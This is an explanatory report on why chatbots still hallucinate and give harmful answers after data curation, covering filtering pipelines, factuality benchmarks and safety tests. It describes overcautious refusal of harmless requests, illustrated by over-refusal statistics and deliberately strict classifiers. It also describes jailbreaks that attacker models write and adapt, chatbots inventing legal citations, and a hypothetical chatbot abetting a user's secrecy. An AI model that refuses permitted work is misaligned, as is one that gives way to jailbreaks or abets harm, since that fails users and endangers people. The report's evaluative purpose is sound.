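# Why chatbots still make factual errors and give harmful answers after their training data has been curated

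## What data curation removes and what it was expected to fix

Data curation means choosing, cleaning, deduplicating, filtering and rewriting the text used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Most of this text comes from the public web, which contains plenty of mistakes, spam and abuse as well as useful information. Developers curate it mainly to get a more capable model from the same amount of computing, but they also hope better text will lead the model to make fewer false statements and give fewer harmful answers.

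### How text becomes a chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and acquires a great deal of knowledge. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that it also picks up the errors, biases and outdated information in the text.

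This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for answers that pass some check.

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of one family of models, so the relative size of each training stage is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a stage of long documents. Post-training came last. The work on the larger model took about 56 days, including 47 for the base model. Developers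 who refer to curated training data usually mean the data used to train the base model.

### The curation pipeline

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive stores page source, so a program must first extract the text of the article or forum post and discard menus, footers and advertisements. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the Chinese company Meituan that draws on twelve years of these crawls. After extraction, a small classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) predicts the language of each document. Meituan's pipeline keeps a page only if the classifier is more than 50% confident that it is in English.

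Curators then apply rules of thumb. A widely used set drops very short pages and pages with too few alphabetic characters, a sign of garbled text. Pages of formulas also have few alphabetic characters and can be dropped by mistake, so Li and colleagues lowered the required share from 0.8 to 0.26 and exempted documents on mathematics, science and code from the rules. Repetition filters check each document for repeated lines and looping paragraphs. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), these filters keep the model from learning repetitive patterns.

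Deduplication compares documents with one another. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three passes:

1. They computed a fingerprint of each document's text and removed exact copies, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
2. They removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. That left 9.8 billion.
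3. They searched for any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly and deleted the surplus copies, which mostly removed boilerplate from inside documents.

Some pages get through all of these steps because their wording differs, even though their content is nearly the same. To catch pages such as state-by-state salary calculators, the Meituan pipeline compares documents by meaning as well as wording.

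Nothing so far bears on whether a page is true. A false rumour in one tidy English article passes every test.

Quality classifiers come closer to the question, but not as close as their name suggests. Developers build one by collecting examples of text they consider good and text they consider ordinary, then training a program to tell them apart. For Olmo 3, the good examples included chatbot conversations and questions from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, while the ordinary ones were a sample of web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade 500,000 documents, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades on nine scales, including coherence, completeness, safety and educational value. They found that their model-based filter rejected pages mainly for garbled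 text, broken sentences and noise, rather than for factual mistakes.

Other developers do try to score documents for truth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists factual accuracy among the measures its pipeline applies to every document, along with grammar, information density and safety. But nobody checks the claims on billions of pages one by one, so such a score can only be an estimate, and confident, well-written falsehoods are the hardest to detect.

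### Filters for harmful text

Filtering out harmful text is a separate branch of data curation. *DataComp-LM* (2024), an influential study of how to select training data, groups the removal of toxic speech with that of private and copyrighted material, as methods with purposes other than improving performance.

The crudest tool is the blocklist, a list of web addresses or words. An address list can remove entire sites known to carry pornography or spam. A word list removes any page that contains a listed word, regardless of how the page uses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which a filter may flag because the article contains the term "self-harm".

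Toxicity classifiers score a text on its whole wording. The best known is Perspective API, a commercial tool trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion, which is much narrower than "harmful". A polite guide to card fraud, for example, is harmful but not toxic in this sense. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on 491 web pages that experts had labelled by hand, and found that it caught about half of the harmful pages and that a fifth of the pages it flagged were not harmful. Such tools also tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority ("I'm a gay man") or uses African American English.

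Mendu and colleagues propose sorting pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". A topical page discusses a harm, as in news of a riot or advice on recovering from addiction, while a toxic page promotes one. In samples from three large web collections, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic by this standard and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. Because topical pages are more common, a filter that confuses the two can easily remove more pages that discuss harm than pages that promote it.

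### Synthetic textbooks

The most radical form of curation replaces web text with text written for training. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could write simple Python programs. Much of the code they found online was hard to learn from because it depended on missing files or did nothing of interest. They argued that training text should be as "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced" as a good textbook.

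They got this data in two ways. First they had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a beginner, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select from about 35 million files. Then they had GPT-3.5 write new textbooks and exercises. A model repeatedly asked for a textbook produces much the same one each time, so they varied the topic and the intended reader in each request. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a later method with the same aim, in which keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl set the subject of each chapter.

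Training data now commonly includes synthetic text. Question-and-answer sets, worked mathematics and reasoning examples from other models make up a large part of the 100 billion tokens that Olmo 3 received after its main pretraining run. Synthetic textbooks can contain made-up facts because language models write them. The prompts in the 2025 recipe were designed to produce factually accurate text, but they cannot guarantee it.

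### Errors, hallucinations and harm

People who hope that clean data will fix chatbots often have several different failures in mind.

A factual error is any false statement in an answer, whatever its cause. For example, a model might say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon because it was trained on thousands of pages containing that claim. In this case, curation can remove those pages from the training data.

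A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence when it does not know the answer. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The initials belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain, among others, and a chatbot that did not know this could have abstained by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to give a specific answer. The models probably did not learn these expansions from any web page,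 in which case there was no page for a filter to remove.

A harmful output abuses people, helps someone do serious harm, or endangers the user. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication because his pharmacist is poisoning it, and the chatbot might praise his vigilance and suggest ways to hide the decision from his family. The advice on secrecy might work, which is what would make it harmful. Some harmful answers are also false, such as bogus medical advice, but others can be entirely accurate, so better facts alone would not prevent them.

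### Why clean data looked like the answer

There is good reason to expect curation to work. Next-token prediction trains a model to imitate its data, so reducing the number of slurs or myths in the data should make the model less likely to produce them. This view is still common. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) hold that the quality of training data largely determines how reliable a model's output is. Kalai and colleagues argue against the conjecture, which they call natural, that removing errors from the data and adding examples of abstention would resolve most hallucinations.

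The first filters for web text had modest aims. The filters for C4, a collection from around 2020, were line-by-line rules that stripped leftover page code and boilerplate. CCNet, from the same period, identified languages and scored how predictable each text was. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out documents that resembled a trusted reference collection. OpenAI had trained its predecessor, GPT-2, on pages that Reddit users linked to, leaving out a list of sexually explicit and offensive forums.

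In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested how readily such models produced toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five models of the time each continue the first half 25 times. They then scored the continuations with Perspective API. When the opening was itself harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. Some of the openings that led every model to produce toxic text were as innocuous as an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". The models could therefore produce abuse without being asked for it, but they lacked the post-training of today's chatbots, and the worst of 25 tries is a poor guide to a typical answer. The scoring was also rough, since Perspective API agreed less well with human judges on machine-written text than on web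 documents.

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of forums. That was about twice the share in an independent replica of the collection. Among documents that appeared in both collections and came from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites of low or mixed reliability. GPT-2 had a 48% chance of producing a toxic continuation, which fell to 23% after further pretraining on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after further pretraining on toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues called for better selection of training data.

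In a contrasting result from the same study, the model CTRL produced markedly less toxic text than the other models when it was steered to write like Wikipedia and given no prompt. When it had to continue a harmless half-sentence from the web, its chance of a toxic continuation was 44%, close to that of the other models. The output therefore depends on the user's words as well as the training data.

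The textbook models of 2023 tested whether curated data would reduce factual errors and harmful answers. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from code to general knowledge with phi-1.5, a small model trained on the earlier code data plus about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 chosen topics. The researchers reported progress on hallucinations and toxic text, "thanks to the absence of web data". They wrote 86 prompts to provoke toxic answers and graded the responses by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34 prompts, while Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B, two larger models trained on web text, failed on 54 and 50.

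That is an improvement, but phi-1.5 still failed on two prompts in five, even though it had seen almost no ordinary web pages. The comparison is loose because the three models differed in size and design as well as in data. The phi-1.5 technical report says the model is "not immune" to toxic output and lists hallucinations among the traits it shares with much larger models.

### What success would look like

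Curation succeeds if it makes a chatbot's errors and harmful answers rarer while preserving its useful ones. Usefulness has to be part of the test because a chatbot that declined every request would never state a falsehood or help a criminal, but nobody would use it.

If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, its error rate (the share of all questions it answers wrongly) is 40%. A new version that gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 25, is clearly better. Another version that gets 20 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 75, has an even lower error rate of 5%, but it gives only a third as many correct answers.

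The same trade-off arises with harm. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a parent whose toddler has just found a bottle of painkillers might ask how many are dangerous, and the chatbot might mistake this for a question about how to poison someone. Curation can cause a similar loss before the model is trained. If a filter removes pages on suicide prevention along with pages that encourage suicide, the model has less to draw on when someone in trouble asks it for help.

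## Measuring how often a chatbot is wrong

To find out whether better training data has made a chatbot more truthful, researchers have to count its errors before and after the change. Errors are easiest to count on short questions with a single checkable answer, since the grader only needs to compare each reply with the right answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a large test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the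 Python 3.13 documentation because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

The chatbot has no search tool or documents and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply. For one question, the chatbot must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement that the chatbot can't be certain without checking a reference counts as an abstention.

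If *c* is the number of correct replies, *p* partly correct, *w* wrong and *a* abstentions, the test yields four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly: *c* / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*).
- The error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly: *w* / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*).
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong replies among those that were not correct: *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*).
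- The net score is accuracy minus error rate, in points. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

The hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is the easiest measure to misread because it excludes every question the model got right.

### Why the rankings disagree

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version of the test. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between those figures is its error rate, about 12%. The other 9% of its replies were abstentions or partly correct. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't fully correct, was therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The accuracy and net score are rounded,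 so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its "Medium" setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy was between 45% and about 66%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the lower figure, reporting that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The upper figure follows from the ranking by net score, where three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places. Carbon would have beaten the third, which scored 64 points, if its accuracy had been above about 66%.

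| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Wrong | 12 | about 2 |
| Partly correct or no answer | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 43 to 64 |

Carbon gave a wrong answer to only about 2% of the questions. Voss describes it as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, but that figure is a percentage of the questions Carbon did not get right, not of all the questions. The same mistake would be much worse with Fable's figure of 57%, because a reader would conclude that the model was wrong more often than right, when it was right more than six times as often as it was wrong.

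Ranking models by hallucination rate alone puts Carbon first, but the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and a model that small probably gets its low rate by declining to answer most questions. Ranking by accuracy instead rewards guessing, because a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

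The net score combines the two by subtracting one right answer for each wrong one. That may suit a pub quiz, but for someone looking up drug doses, a wrong answer might easily do four times as much harm as a right answer does good. With that weighting, Fable's score drops to 31 and Carbon's is at least 35, which reverses their order. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they first tested.

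### The trend since November 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test launched in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, although it had neither the highest accuracy nor the lowest hallucination rate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its "high" setting) shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49 questions in 100 wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it also gave more wrong answers than right ones because its accuracy was just 16%.

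By April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 26 points and ranked second among 367 models, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Fable scored 67 later that year, on a different set of questions. In October Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which leaves out "saturated" questions, meaning those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67. But those two scores are not on the same scale, and measuring exactly how much models have improved would require comparing scores on a single version.

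The hallucination rate should be less sensitive to the change. Dropping a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. The lowest hallucination rate on the test fell from 26% to 4% in about a year.

That large improvement is not evidence for data curation in particular, because developers changed the size of their models, the training data and the post-training over the same year. A league table can't separate the effects of these changes.

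### Scoring long answers claim by claim

People often ask chatbots for explanations, summaries or advice, and the reply may contain thirty statements of which two are false. Marking the whole reply "correct" or "wrong" would lose most of that information. Researchers therefore also score long answers claim by claim:

1. They split the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "She was born in Leeds in 1931 and studied medicine" becomes three claims: that the woman was born in Leeds, that she was born in 1931, and that she studied medicine.
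2. They look up each claim in a reference, such as an encyclopedia or search results, and mark it as supported or not. On most tests a language model does both of these steps, because people are too slow and expensive.
3. They divide the number of supported claims by the total.

If the woman was in fact born in 1933, the sentence scores two out of three.

A chatbot can raise this score by saying less. An answer that said only "She was a doctor" would get full marks if that were true. Testers can guard against this by also comparing the number of true claims in the answer with the number a good answer would need. A true but obscure claim also looks like an error if the reference doesn't mention it. All claims usually count equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong diagnosis.

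A chatbot whose individual claims are usually true can still have a low chance of giving an answer with no errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being entirely true. Which figure better describes the chatbot depends on what the reader will do with the answer.

(When the reference is a document that the user supplied, the same method measures fidelity to that document, which is a different thing from truth.)

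### Tests closer to everyday questions

A chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on the standard its answers must meet. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a British technology company. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Across the 17 models still in service, 43% of answers passed. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, passed 61% of the time.

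The other 57% of answers counted as failures, but more than half of these were incomplete, including the 18.4% that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated regulatory guidance made up another 2.3% of failures. Counting omissions is reasonable because a missing deadline can cost someone a lot of money, but "wrong 57% of the time" suggests that the chatbots made things up far more often than they did. Saturn's customers are financial advice firms, which may benefit if people distrust free alternatives.

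The study is still useful for comparisons because it held every model to the same standard. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Only 12% of answers passed on hard questions, where several tax rules interact, and only 54% passed on the easiest, which covered general financial matters and required no calculation.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has looked at fewer questions in more detail. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. They then marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

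Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and several described a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations. Removing false pages from the training data would not easily prevent these errors, because a page giving last year's benefit rate was true when it was written, and a page about English rules may be accurate about England.

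The study's 22 questions are enough to show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make, but too few to give a reliable error rate for British civic questions as a whole. The measured error rate also depends heavily on which questions are asked. In a trial that Full Fact (2026) published in August, several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and some still did so after the charity had published its own articles on them. The subjects included wars, AI-generated images and supposed royal feuds. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* later put the number of major errors in the dozens.

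Two days after the August trial appeared, a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had more encouraging results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. These results don't contradict Full Fact's, because the questions were different. Either set of results alone would be misleading about how chatbots handle rumours.

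### Getting the same question right every time

A chatbot may also answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, a problem the title of Full Fact's study refers to. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers even if the model hasn't changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers checked whether a model answered correctly on a single try, at least once across several tries and variants, and every time.

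The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and all five solved every group at least once. When the researchers required consistent success, the average fell to 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will experience the same drop over repeated tries, which a single-try score doesn't measure. Among weaker models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was as wide as 80 percentage points.

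These percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. A new question entered the exam only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly at least once in four tries, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. Most of the failures weren't factual errors either, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The exam is better evidence about consistency than about false statements.

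Its lesson about repetition also applies to factual tests, even when their total scores are stable. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores hardly changed, so they use a single run. Random variation averages out over thousands of questions. The individual answers may still vary between runs, which matters to someone relying on a chatbot for one particular fact. A developer who compares two versions of a model on a few dozen questions should therefore ask each question several times, and report how many each version got right every time as well as its average score.

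### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what they are measuring. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers on text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Others used it for contradictions of a source document, faulty reasoning or uncertain answers. Of 24 lead authors who replied to a survey, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

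AA-Omniscience counts a reply as an abstention only if it gives no answer. "I'm not sure, but perhaps 28.0" would therefore count as wrong and raise the hallucination rate, even though it warns the user. Kim and colleagues would classify it as expressed uncertainty. The AA-Omniscience rate also includes errors that the model learned from its training data, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

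Kim and colleagues propose a way to separate two kinds of confident error. They repeat the question with different wording, slightly different instructions and different amounts of randomness, but without adding hints. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the model evidently had access to the fact. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation".

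More training data on a subject might cure a confabulation, since the model seems to lack the knowledge or be unable to reach it. It is less clearly the remedy for a semantic illusion, where rewording the question may be enough. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and found that the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. About 15% of the papers they examined concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those papers had not checked whether rephrasing the question would be enough.

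Lucky guesses can distort the test's results. For the median semantic illusion, one model answered only 17% of the rephrased questions correctly and the other 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, particularly where few answers were plausible. A single correct answer permanently moves a question out of the "confabulation" group, so each added rephrasing gives a lucky guess another chance to change the label. In practice, the labels settled after about ten rephrasings.

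The labels can also differ from what a user sees. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a false date, but says "I don't know" when the researchers rephrase the question. If no version produces the right date, Kim and colleagues label the question as uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though a user who asked it the first way was confidently given a false date.

### Grading mistakes and leaked questions

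Models do most of the grading, so some of the errors counted against a chatbot are the grader's. Jackson and colleagues compared several graders with human markers and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the humans. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, and reported that scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust. Presumably the old graders rejected some good answers.

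Small grading mistakes matter most for the best models. If a chatbot gets 60 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 38, its hallucination rate is 5%, or 2 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If the grader wrongly rejects one in fifty of the right answers, the measured rate rises to nearly 8%, and more than a third of the recorded errors are correct answers. A difference of a few points between careful models is therefore hard to interpret without reading the replies marked wrong. The answer key may also contain errors, because an AI agent wrote the questions and answers, though people reviewed them.

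Questions that have leaked into the training data have the opposite effect and make the score too high, because a model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without knowing much about the subject. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping most of its questions private. It originally published 600 of the 6,000, which lets it compare scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. If developers had widely trained on the published questions, the public scores should have been higher. One or two models could still have been trained on them without noticeably changing the average.

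The facts behind the questions come from published sources, so many of them are probably in the training data. A test of factual recall is supposed to measure whether the model learned them.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and a chatbot asked for suitable cases may invent some, with plausible names and dates. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 court cases in the United States involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers submitted 15 cases that didn't exist and eight made-up quotations, and the resulting sanctions totaled more than $110,000.

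These errors had real consequences, and they got past professionals who had good reason to check. But the count can't show how often chatbots invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot's help. The count rose about eightfold over the year, which would have happened even if the share of such filings with a fake citation had halved while their number grew sixteenfold. The count also depends on how hard people look, and judges and opposing lawyers who have heard about fake citations are more likely to search for them. The tracker leaves out fakes that nobody notices and those that a careful lawyer deletes before filing, even though these are chatbot errors too.

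## Measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful answers

Harmful answers are harder to count than factual errors because there is no answer key. Someone who asks a chatbot for an 800-calorie-a-day eating plan might be a patient whose doctor has prescribed a very low-calorie diet, or a 15-year-old with an eating disorder. The same reply could help one and endanger the other, and the grader often can't tell which of them is asking.

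Developers deal with this by writing policies on what their chatbots may do, then grading answers against them. A new model usually comes with a system card, a report on how the developer tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance, so the diet plan might pass as an answer to an adult but fail as an answer to a teenager. A policy change can also change a model's score even if its answers stay the same, which is one reason OpenAI gives for not comparing figures across its system cards.

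Harm can also build up over a conversation. A woman might mention that she is giving away her dog, and twenty messages later ask how early a pharmacy will refill her sleeping pills. Neither message is alarming alone, but together they may be signs that she is considering suicide. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. A test that sends one message and grades one reply will therefore miss some of the worst failures.

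Counting unsafe answers can also hide differences in severity. An insulting joke and usable advice on making a weapon may each count as one unsafe answer, so a model's percentage of unsafe answers can fall because it makes fewer insulting jokes, even if it still gives the weapon advice.

### Toxicity scores

RealToxicityPrompts (2020), the oldest of the common tests, avoids most of these problems by measuring only the toxicity of the text a model produces to continue a prompt.

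A toxicity score depends on how many continuations the researchers draw. If each has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many continuations they drew.

This test suits base models better than chatbots, whose harmful answers are often perfectly polite.

### Forbidden requests

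A more direct test is to send the chatbot a list of requests that it should not fulfil, sorted by type of harm. A grader, usually another language model with the policy in its instructions, marks each reply as safe or unsafe.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often ChatGPT's default model gave safe replies before and after an update in October 2025. The updated model's replies were safe 71% of the time on threatening harassment, 89% on requests for self-harm instructions and 96% on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average conversations.

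Tests like this are good for comparing two models on the same difficult cases. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the newer version of the set. The company tested the model without the additional safeguards used in ChatGPT, so users may receive harmful answers less often than the model writes them.

People who want a forbidden answer seldom ask for it plainly. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. For the Astra card, OpenAI had other models write jailbreaks and counted how often each chatbot refused to help:

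| Jailbreaks resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Judging by the margins of error, each row is probably based on a few hundred prompts. OpenAI instructed the attacking models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Its 94% failure rate on attempts to extract dangerous biology therefore applies to these prompts, not to all such attempts. Astra's high scores are more informative, particularly since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. Still, new attacks aimed at Astra would probably work more often than these did.

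A determined user can also keep trying. A model that resists 97% of attacks has a 54% chance of resisting 20 in a row, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which the attacker reads each reply and adapts, and the model fails if it gives unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

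None of the tests described so far penalises over-refusal, so testers add harmless requests that share words or subjects with forbidden ones. These might include a student's question about how vaccines weaken a virus or a novelist's question about how police investigate a stabbing. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the chatbot declines.

OpenAI's biology test includes both kinds of request, along with "dual-use" requests, which could serve either research or an attack. The Astra card also has results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological threats. SecureBio used its own test, BioTIER. If a reply wasn't an outright refusal, a group of models judged whether it avoided giving a substantive answer.

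| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: severe, answered safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI's test: dual-use, answered safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI's test: harmless, not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio's test: harmful, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's test: harmless, allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Both tests found that Astra helps less often with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones more often, but they differ greatly in how safe they make it look. In OpenAI's test, Astra failed on one severe request in 500. In SecureBio's, it let through about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, even with additional safeguards in place. The tests used different prompts and different judgements of what a chatbot should decline. SecureBio had also noted when it tested Sol that the answers that got through could vary substantially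 in how dangerous they were. SecureBio's result is the more independent of the two, although OpenAI gave it access and published the figures.

Whether the change from Sol to Astra is an improvement depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 biology requests are harmful, and that the chatbot treats all 10,000 as it treated SecureBio's. Moving from Sol to Astra would stop one or two more harmful requests and block about 370 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to an epidemic, but not if they could lead only to a ruined experiment. In practice, the increase in blocked harmless requests would probably be smaller, because most biology questions look less suspicious than those in a test of over-refusal.

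OpenAI reports that, across its broader set of sensitive subjects, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, also did well against jailbreaks, but OpenAI says that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Anthropic found the same tension in coding tasks related to cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless uses while it worked to make the classifiers more accurate. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.

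### Long conversations about self-harm, delusion and illness

To test how a chatbot behaves over many messages, developers usually have a second model play the user:

1. The tester writes a character and a situation, such as a man who has stopped sleeping and believes that a television presenter is sending him messages.
2. The second model plays the man, responds to what the chatbot says, and may push it to agree with him.
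3. A grader reads the conversation and judges whether the chatbot encouraged the belief, missed signs of danger or failed to suggest help.

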